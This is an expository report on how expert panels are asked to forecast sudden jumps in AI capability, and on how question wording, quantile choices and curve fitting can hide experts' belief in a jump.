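# Eliciting forecasts of sudden jumps in AI capability from expert panels

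## What a panel forecast is, and what counts as a sudden jump

A panel forecast is built from the separate judgments of a chosen group of people. In artificial intelligence, the group usually consists of researchers in the field, sometimes with generalist forecasters added. They estimate either a date (when an AI system will first be able to do some task) or a level (what the best system will score on some test by the end of next year). Elicitation is the procedure for turning their beliefs into stated numbers and reasons.

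Experts may not be able to do this well. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), who surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gave two reasons for doubt. A long study had found that experts forecast politics less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI progress depends on scientific breakthroughs, which may be even harder to predict. But they argued that progress in many technical fields has been very regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, and that experts can use this regularity. They added that combining many people's predictions can be much more accurate than using a random person's. This argument from regularity is a good reason to ask a panel about a smooth trend, but it gives much less support to a panel's forecast of a jump, because a jump is a departure from the regular pattern.

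Planners still want to know about that case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, advises decision-makers to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising around one date. It also calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities. Decision-makers who follow this advice need to know whether any panel members expected a jump, and how strongly.

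### From the question to the published number

An elicitation starts with a question that specifies the capability, how it will be measured and the date. Each panellist answers individually. In some designs, the organisers then show the panel a summary of all the answers and invite revisions. The Delphi method does this anonymously over several rounds. Next, the organisers merge the answers into one forecast. They can repeat the question months later to see whether beliefs have changed, and score the forecasts once the outcome is known, but few panels include every step.

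A complete forecast of a future score is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible score, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Panellists rarely write out the whole distribution and instead give a few quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a forecaster puts a stated share of the probability. For example, a panellist whose 25% quantile is 37 thinks there is a 25% chance that the score will be below 37. The 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are called quartiles. The 50% quantile is also called the median, and the forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below it. Organisers also speak of the median of a panel, which is the middle answer when all the panellists' answers are sorted by size.

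In Grace and colleagues' survey, each researcher gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of some event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance of this happening within nine.

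### Jumps, trend breaks and thresholds

People use the word "discontinuity" for several different events, and a panellist can expect one of them without expecting the others.

A jump is a single step in measured capability far above what the earlier trend implied for that date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of such a step in years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) divides the gain since the last record by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so the trend implies 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. It arrived in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

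The group applied this measure to 38 trends in the history of technology, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, and found that 63 events had produced 88 jumps of at least ten years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 48 of those events departed from trends so unclear that the departure was hardly remarkable. Ten of the remaining fifteen put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained no jump of at least ten years, though AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump of a little over five years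 in chess in 2007.

All these figures depend on a judgment about what the earlier trend was. The steamship Great Eastern was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships of the period had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Two panellists who agree on every future measurement can therefore still disagree about whether a jump took place, because they assume different earlier trends.

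A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a large step from one model to the next. The best-known recent candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggests that the rate may have been faster since 2024. METR's revised estimates, released in January (METR, 2026), give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 89 days from 2024 onward. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

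The size of the break is less certain. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which flattens the recent slope somewhat. METR published a further update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time after that update as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, though the figure is second-hand from The Information. All of these estimates are well below 196 days, so the break itself looks fairly solid.

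By METR's numbers, AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off is also of little use for AI. With a doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress is more than 18 doublings, a factor of about 400,000. Much smaller jumps could badly surprise people. A more realistic case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, released only two months before. If horizons normally double every seven months, a doubling in two months is a jump of about five months' progress. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

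A trend break is hard to tell from a jump while it is happening. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a working rule that researchers keep the old rate as their best guess after one surprising point and start a new trend only after two in a row. Even with this rule, the answer can depend on which systems a forecaster can see. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the line through the company's test scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, and that METR's range for the present speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could instead be read as showing a single jump at the model called Claude Mythos, with the old rate otherwise unchanged. Thezvi thinks the scores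 of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading, but a panellist outside the company would have had to forecast without those scores.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress also tend to come together. Grace counted 15 trends that had a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a panellist who expects a jump should also expect faster progress after it. But a panellist who expects faster progress need not expect a jump. AI systems that speed up AI research could produce very fast growth, yet AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before.

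A threshold is a level of capability at which a system becomes good enough for some use. Crossing it can have sudden effects even if the capability grew smoothly. Grace's example is aircraft, which improved year by year after 1903. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records up to 1976. But for most of the period before 1919, no plane had the range to fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop, so rising airspeeds had no effect on the record for the crossing. In 1919 a modified bomber made the flight at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners, a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Anyone tracking aircraft range could have predicted this jump. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and a rocket had to travel far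 faster than the existing record to reach across an ocean.

People disagree about which measurements of AI are relevant to the thresholds that matter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the research tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a panellist could correctly forecast when METR's time horizon will pass a working week and still be wrong by years about when anyone can hand a week of work to AI.

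### How a score can leap while ability climbs steadily

Test scores bring a further difficulty, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A common way to model success on a task is the logistic curve; METR fits one for each AI system, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, to relate the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the expected score *s* depends on a quantity *x*:

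*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), or equivalently *x* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

Here *x* is the log-odds of success, and one can think of it as the system's ability minus the difficulty of the test. A score of 5% corresponds to *x* = −2.94 and a score of 95% to *x* = +2.94, so the distance between them is about 5.9 units. Let ability grow by exactly one unit a month, with no change of pace at all:

| Month | Log-odds | Score |
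|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.94 | 13% |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 74% |
| 5 | 2.06 | 89% |
| 6 | 3.06 | 96% |

The system goes from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything in six months. Whether this counts as a jump depends on how the forecaster extrapolates. One month before the table begins, the score was 1.9%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through 1.9% and 5% expects a gain of about three points a month, so the month 6 score arrives about 23 months earlier than expected. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth from the same two points expects the score to multiply by 2.6 every month, so it arrives about three months later than expected. A forecaster who draws the straight line in log-odds expects the score exactly when it arrives.

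Scores on real benchmarks climb more gradually because the tasks differ in difficulty. Even tasks that take people a similar amount of time differ a good deal. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A percentage score can rise faster or slower than the ability it measures, so a forecast of a jump has to name the quantity expected to jump. A panellist who forecasts a jump in a benchmark score may expect only another six months of ordinary progress in the underlying ability.

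### A panel of ten

The rest of this report uses an invented panel of ten as its running example. The panellists forecast the best score that any AI system will have reached on a benchmark, marked from 0 to 100, by a fixed date. Eight of them expect about 40. Their distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 5, so each gives about a two-in-three chance to a score between 35 and 45. The other two expect about 95 with a standard deviation of 2, so they are more certain than the eight. These two hold a minority view, which is a forecast that belongs to a small part of the panel and lies far from the panel's middle. Nobody on the panel thinks a score of 70 is at all likely.

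We can't tell from the figure of 95 alone why the two panellists chose it. They may expect a jump in ability. They may think that the trend has already broken and that the other eight are extrapolating from an obsolete rate. Or they may expect the same steady growth as everyone else and disagree only about how far it has already got. The gap between 40 and 95 is 3.4 units of log-odds, which is a little over three months of progress at the pace in the table. Only their rationales, the written reasons that panellists give for their forecasts, could show which explanation is right.

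When the ten central estimates are sorted by size, the fifth and sixth are both 40, so the panel's median is 40. It would still be 40 if the two dissenters had expected 41, so readers who see only the median can't tell how far the dissenters are from the rest of the panel.

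## How the form of the question limits the answer

The two dissenters on the panel of ten are almost certain of a very high score, but a panellist can also take a jump seriously without expecting one. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance to a score near 40 and a 20% chance to a score near 95, with the same spreads as before. This belief has two peaks, with only about a 2% chance of a score between 50 and 90. The organisers will learn of the upper peak only if they ask for a kind of number that reveals it.

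### Probabilities, point estimates and dates

The most direct form asks for a probability at a fixed date, such as the chance that some system will score at least 90. An expert who thinks a jump is possible answers 20%, which reveals that view only because the organisers happened to choose 90. If they had chosen 50, the expert would have answered 22%, and so might a colleague who thinks the score could rise slightly above 50 but no further. The organisers need several thresholds to tell these two experts apart.

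The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks some of its questions as point estimates, where the expert gives a single number for the outcome. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that LEAP scores these estimates by squared error, so forecasters do best by reporting the average of their beliefs. If an expert sees an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of one near 95, that average is 51 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95), which lies in the gap between the two. An expert with the same beliefs who took the question to mean the most likely score would answer 40. The organisers would have no reason to suspect from either answer that the expert saw a real chance of a score near 95.

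Many AI surveys ask for dates instead of scores. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance that a breakthrough will bring some milestone within three years, and otherwise expects it in about 40 years, give or take eight. If the organisers fix the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and ask for the years, this expert answers roughly 1½, 37 and 49 years from now. These answers show that the milestone could come soon, but they don't show the long lull afterwards, when the expert thinks it is unlikely to arrive. Someone whose probability builds up steadily over the next few decades could give the same three numbers. If the organisers instead fix the years at 10, 20 and 40 and ask for the probabilities, the expert answers 20%, 20% and 60%. These answers show the lull, but not whether the early 20% belongs to the next three years or to the whole decade.

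Fixed-probability questions are also hard to answer for people who think an event may never happen. Müller and Bostrom added a box marked "never" in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey from the early 2010s. Without such a box, respondents may enter enormous numbers instead, as a few evidently did in a later survey by AI Impacts. The mean answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every job was 784,000 years away, although the median was 70 years.

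### The same belief at two different dates

A survey can name a year and ask how likely the milestone is by then, or name a probability and ask by what year the milestone will be that likely. Both forms pick points from one rising curve, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by each future year. A person with settled beliefs should give answers on the same curve in either form. But in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of researchers, the two forms produced different forecasts on every question about timing, as they had in the pilot studies.

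Grace has led four rounds of this survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers were randomly split between the two forms of the question. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outdo human workers at every task. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the same chance on HLMI within 34 years.

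The same factor of two appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting, as listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Researchers asked for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. Other researchers, asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. One group's median put a 10% chance at five years and the other's put it at ten.

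*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a difference of similar size in a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Asking for the year by which a fixed probability would be reached produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for the probability by a fixed year. No demographic variable in the same model significantly predicted timeline length. Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, and AI Impacts averages the two with equal weight.

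Switching from fixed years to fixed probabilities between two rounds could move the forecast by 17 years without any change in the panel's beliefs. That is more than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years closer over a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The description of the milestone has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance. The figures for 2016 to 2023 come from the two papers by Grace's teams. Those for the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results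 published this September.

| Survey round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also have read the occupations question as being about adoption, although it asks about feasibility. A third possibility, which matters more for forecasting jumps, is that working through examples pushed their dates back. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople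 and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable. If the examples did have this effect, asking about a technology step by step could make a sudden change seem less likely to respondents, though nobody has tested this explanation separately from the others.

Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of them. Six of the seven gave only the earlier date, the one for HLMI.

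### From three points to a curve

Three year-probability pairs leave most of a person's forecast unspecified, so the AI Impacts team fills in the rest with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with at most one peak and a long tail to the right. For each respondent, the team picks the curve that minimises the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Respondents never see the fitted curve. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the three points but usually not all three.

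Adamczewski checked the fits one by one. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In these, the curve passed through two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%.

A gamma curve would misrepresent the forecast of an expert who hopes for an early breakthrough. The best fit to points at 1½, 37 and 49 years passes through the last two but misses the first, which cuts the chance of arrival within three years from 20% to practically zero.

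Other survey teams have dropped the gamma distribution for this reason. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, departed from its analysis plan to do so. Its team first tried a metalog, a curve that can take many shapes, and switched to other families of curves when the metalog failed their checks. Adamczewski used his own curves, which always pass through all three points.

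He then found that this hardly changed the survey's combined forecast. Changing the measure of error made little difference either. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. The choice to report tasks, occupations or both had a large effect, as did the choice to combine the individual curves by their mean or their median.

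The choice of curve probably isn't a serious problem for anyone who wants the survey's median date. I would worry more about individual forecasts of a jump, because poorly fitted curves miss the points where an early breakthrough would show up.

 

A flexible curve would keep the early 10%, but its shape between 1½ and 37 years would still be a guess. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, tested such guesses using 49 past studies in which experts had stated their uncertainty as quantiles. Where the experts had given five quantiles, the team deleted two and tried to recover them from the other three. Neither the metalog nor a simpler curve made of flat segments recovered them effectively, so organisers can't count on calculating a quantile later if they don't ask for it.

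### How quartiles hide a 20% chance

When LEAP asks about a quantity such as the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, it typically asks for the three quartiles. The expert discussed earlier sees an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of one near 95. The lower peak holds 80% of the probability, so the upper quartile lies inside it, at the point below which 75/80, or about 94%, of that peak falls. If the peak is a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the upper quartile is 47.7. The same method gives 41.6 for the median and 37.6 for the lower quartile.

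The next table compares these answers with those of two colleagues. One doesn't believe in a jump at all. The other also sees a 20% chance of a higher score, but expects that score to be near 55.

| Belief | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 40 for certain | 36.6 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 46.4 |
| 20% chance of about 55 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 55 |
| 20% chance of about 95 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 95 |

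The last two people give identical quartiles. Their upper quartile is a little further from the median than their lower one, but this could just as well come from mild optimism.

The general rule follows from a line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability of the jump, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance of a score below *x* if no jump happens. If the jump would land well above all the ordinary scores, the upper quartile is the *x* that solves

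(1 − *p*) × *F*(*x*) = 0.75, or *F*(*x*) = 0.75 / (1 − *p*).

As long as *p* is below 0.25, the right-hand side is less than 1, and an ordinary score solves the equation. The quartiles therefore cannot show a well-separated upward jump until its probability passes 25%, when it appears all at once. An expert who gives the jump 24% has an upper quartile of 51, while one who gives it 26% has an upper quartile of 91. Organisers who saw an answer move from 51 to 91 would probably think that the panellist had dramatically changed their mind.

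LEAP then fits a curve to each panellist's quartiles. It uses a beta distribution when the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage score does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. For the expert with the hidden jump, the best beta curve has a mean of about 42 and a standard deviation of about 7.5. It comes within one point of all three quartiles, so the fit appears sound. But under this curve, the chance of a score above 60 is about 1%, and the chance of a score above 90 is less than one in a trillion. The expert puts both chances at about 20%.

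Murphy and colleagues warn that their procedure extrapolates below the lower quartile and above the upper one, and that the results may be less reliable there. This can also affect their estimate of the panellists' uncertainty. They attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within each person's forecast and 51% to disagreement between people. The expert's true standard deviation is about 22, three times that of the fitted curve. If many panellists hold beliefs like the expert's, their uncertainty is larger than LEAP's figure implies, but the quartiles aren't enough to tell how many do.

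### Asking for more of the distribution

The easiest remedy is to ask for quantiles further out. The expert's 90% quantile is 95, which separates this belief from the other two in the table. By the same algebra as before, a 90% quantile can reveal a jump with a probability above 10%, and a 95% quantile can reveal one with a probability above 5%. Experts in the Classical Model, an established method for combining expert judgments, routinely give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, sometimes with the quartiles.

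An outer quantile still doesn't reveal a gap. Someone with a long, smooth upper tail could also answer 38, 42, 48 and 95, and would consider a score of 70 quite possible. To see the difference, organisers can divide the scale into ranges and ask for the probability of each:

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | 2% |
| 30 to 50 | 76% |
| 50 to 70 | 2% |
| 70 to 90 | Less than 1% |
| 90 to 100 | 20% |

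Both peaks are now visible, and the organisers can publish the answers without fitting any curve.

LEAP already does something similar for a few broad questions. It asks for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will reach each level of a "technological Richter scale", which runs from a commercially successful product to an event on the scale of the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 32% chance to an impact at least as great as that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. LEAP also asks for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios by 2030. The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario, in which AI systems match or surpass the best human abilities in most fields. If LEAP had instead asked for quartiles on a numerical scale of progress, the answers of a panellist who gave rapid progress a 23% chance might not have shown it, because that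 23% would lie above the 75th percentile.

The wording of the scenario question is ambiguous. It asks what percentage of LEAP's panellists will pick each scenario in 2030. An answer of 23% for the rapid scenario could come from someone who sees a 23% chance that every panellist will pick it, or from someone who is sure that 23% of them will.

Ranges take experts more effort than quartiles. Five ranges at three dates require 15 numbers where quartiles require nine, and LEAP's median expert already spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions. The organisers also have to choose the boundaries in advance. If their top range is "50 and above", the forecasts can't distinguish a jump to 95 from a result slightly above 50. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities greatly affects experts' answers, so the choice of boundaries may affect them too.

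Some input tools let forecasters draw several peaks. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets them build a distribution from several curves, each with its own position, width and weight. The expert could enter one curve at 40 and a smaller one at 95. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of procedures for running expert panels, includes a "roulette" method in which experts place chips in bins to show where they think the probability lies. Two separate piles of chips would represent the jump well, but if the facilitator fits a one-peaked curve to them, the jump is lost again. LEAP's screen lets panellists drag values on a chart or type them in, so for a quantile question they can enter only the requested quantiles.

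All of these remedies rely on people's judgments about unlikely outcomes, and there are reasons to distrust those judgments. Rongen and colleagues note that errors in the tails of expert judgments typically reflect overconfidence, with outcomes falling outside the experts' stated ranges too often. In the AI Impacts data, at least 15% of the researchers asked about the full automation of labour within 50 years gave it a 0% chance. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople were 100% certain that machines would be able to do the job by 2073. Some of these people may have been rounding, but a forecast of exactly 0% treats the outcome as impossible.

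Organisers can test panellists on questions with known answers, as the Classical Model does, but checking small probabilities takes many questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the outcome should exceed the 95% quantile about once in 20 questions. On a ten-question test, there is a 60% chance that this never happens, so organisers would learn very little about the expert's calibration in the upper tail, where a jump would fall.

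## Asking about a jump directly

Organisers can ask forecasters about a jump directly rather than relying on it to show up in their quantiles. They first ask how likely a jump is before the deadline. Then they ask for two conditional forecasts of the score, one that assumes the jump happens and one that assumes it doesn't.

The law of total probability puts the pieces back together. If *J* stands for the jump and the vertical bar means "given", the chance of a score of at least *s* is

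P(score ≥ *s*) = P(*J*) × P(score ≥ *s* | *J*) + (1 − P(*J*)) × P(score ≥ *s* | no *J*).

The expert who sees an 80% chance of a score near 40 and a 20% chance of a jump to a score near 95 would answer 20% to the first question. The expert would then give quartiles of 37, 40 and 43 without a jump, and 94, 95 and 96 with one. These seven numbers show both peaks, including the upper one that three quartiles for the whole belief hid.

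On the panel of ten, the split also separates people whose forecasts looked identical. Let a jump mean that one new system beats the previous record by at least 30 points before the deadline, and suppose the panellists answer like this:

| Panellists | Chance of a jump | Score with a jump | Score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight, each | 5% | 85 | 40 |
| First dissenter | 99% | 95 | 45 |
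| Second dissenter | 1% | 97 | 95 |

Both dissenters still forecast about 95, but only the first expects a jump. The second expects ordinary improvements to get there without a single large step. The eight now give a jump a 5% chance, though their bell curves around 40 did not allow for one.

The organisers need to recombine each person's answers before merging them across the panel. With narrow spreads around each score, this gives an average chance of 24% for a score above 70 and 14% for a jump. If the organisers first took the median answer to each question (5%, 85 and 40) and recombined those, they would lose both dissenters' views again and get only a 5% chance of a score above 70.

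### What AI experts have been asked

Grace and colleagues put three questions about an "intelligence explosion" into their 2016 survey of researchers, and the same questions returned in 2022 and 2023. The idea is a feedback loop: AI systems do most research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress keeps speeding up. One question sets out the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asks how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". The other two assume that HLMI already exists and ask what will follow. Grace and colleagues report these median answers, each from between 213 and 386 people:

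| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people in all professions 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

A researcher can accept the argument in the first row and still think the effect unlikely, because the argument is only that the loop *could* have this effect. The questions about faster progress specify dates, but they describe a trend break. Only the question about AI becoming vastly better than people within two years comes close to describing a jump in capability, and its median answer is 10%.

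All the dated answers also assume that HLMI has arrived, so they aren't probabilities for any calendar year. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Multiplying that by 20% gives a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by then and dramatically faster progress follows within two years. This assumes that the 20% doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, which many respondents might reject.

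The medians hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may treat what follows HLMI as a separate question from when it arrives. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 20% even when many answers shift slightly.

A pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute used a much tighter definition, based on "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much, counts as a fourfold increase. The survey asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from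 the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

This wording fixes the earlier trend, the size of the acceleration and the deadline, which leaves forecasters much less to dispute afterwards. Even so, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. When the survey then asked about extreme events given such an acceleration, the two groups were therefore partly forecasting for different scenarios. Their answers stayed far apart, though it is unclear how much of the gap came from the different interpretations. The medians are also fragile, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

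Organisers can also specify the trend by showing forecasters a chart. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) showed conference attendees a chart on which the computing used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, and asked for the probability that this would continue for five years and for ten. The chart gives everyone the same baseline, but a low answer could mean that the forecaster expects a slowdown, a speed-up or a jump. A question about jumps would have to offer these as separate answers.

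LEAP has used the two-part form to ask for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists. Then they said when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% for the first part and quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the second.

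People who think AGI may never arrive can say so in the first part. But readers have to combine the parts to get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, and the headline year of 2050 makes this step easy to miss. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. That chance reaches 50% only around 2057, assuming a straight line between the published quartiles. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

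The organisers designed an earlier wave, from late 2025, to elicit forecasts about the feedback loop itself, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The published highlights concern possible signs of the loop. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by then, up from $14.2 million. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 there would be three companies worth $10 billion with no more than five employees each.

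None of these answers gives the probability of the loop. To infer an explosion from a sign, one needs to know how likely the sign would be with an explosion and without one. The panellists disagree about this in their rationales, because some of them attribute high valuations to a bubble.

### Menus of scenarios

LEAP's broadest question about the pace of progress offers three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Chicago Fed working paper, use the same kind of menu and summarise it along these lines:

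| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research shrink to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Physical work | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |

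The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and a capability counts only if it is about as cheap and reliable as a human. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert expected 28% of panellists to pick the slow scenario. With the 23% for rapid, that leaves 49% for moderate.

The rapid scenario specifies how capable AI will be in 2030 but not how it got there, so a high figure for it doesn't show that forecasters expect a jump. LEAP's eighth wave also asked when the rapid scenario will arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that wave doesn't report the answers. Even if forecasters gave a very early date, researchers would still need to ask them how large the individual steps would be.

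The more serious complaint is that the choice of scenarios may shape the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that even in the slow scenario, AI can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, do an hour's well-defined work as well as a competent human assistant, and plan and book a family holiday. Respondents cannot choose a scenario with less progress than this. If they treat the slow scenario as the minimum, or the middle one as the sensible default, the choice of scenarios raises their forecasts. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of near-stagnation.

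Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied under Bouchard's post that panellists choose the scenario that matches best, so the slow option also covers a world with less progress than it describes. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. More scenarios would cover the possibilities better but make the survey longer and the answers more careless. Murphy added that the question was never meant to capture extreme outcomes, and that LEAP has other questions for those.

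The "best match" rule addresses the complaint that the menu has no place for stagnation, but not the complaint about anchoring, since an option can influence people even when they understand how to use it. As Bouchard says, measuring the bias would take at least two versions of the question. Another commenter noted that people who disagree about what AI can do today will pick different scenarios even if they expect identical progress from here. This is a particular problem for forecasting jumps, because a jump is defined by its distance from the starting point.

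The best argument for menus may be that other questions can be conditioned on the same scenarios. A page of text can describe a world of rapid progress as fully as a great many benchmark scores would.

### Forecasts that start from a condition

Karger's team asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for economic forecasts, first with no condition and then under the slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios. They also asked for the probability of each scenario. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Given rapid progress, economists forecast growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their forecasts also varied much more under that condition.

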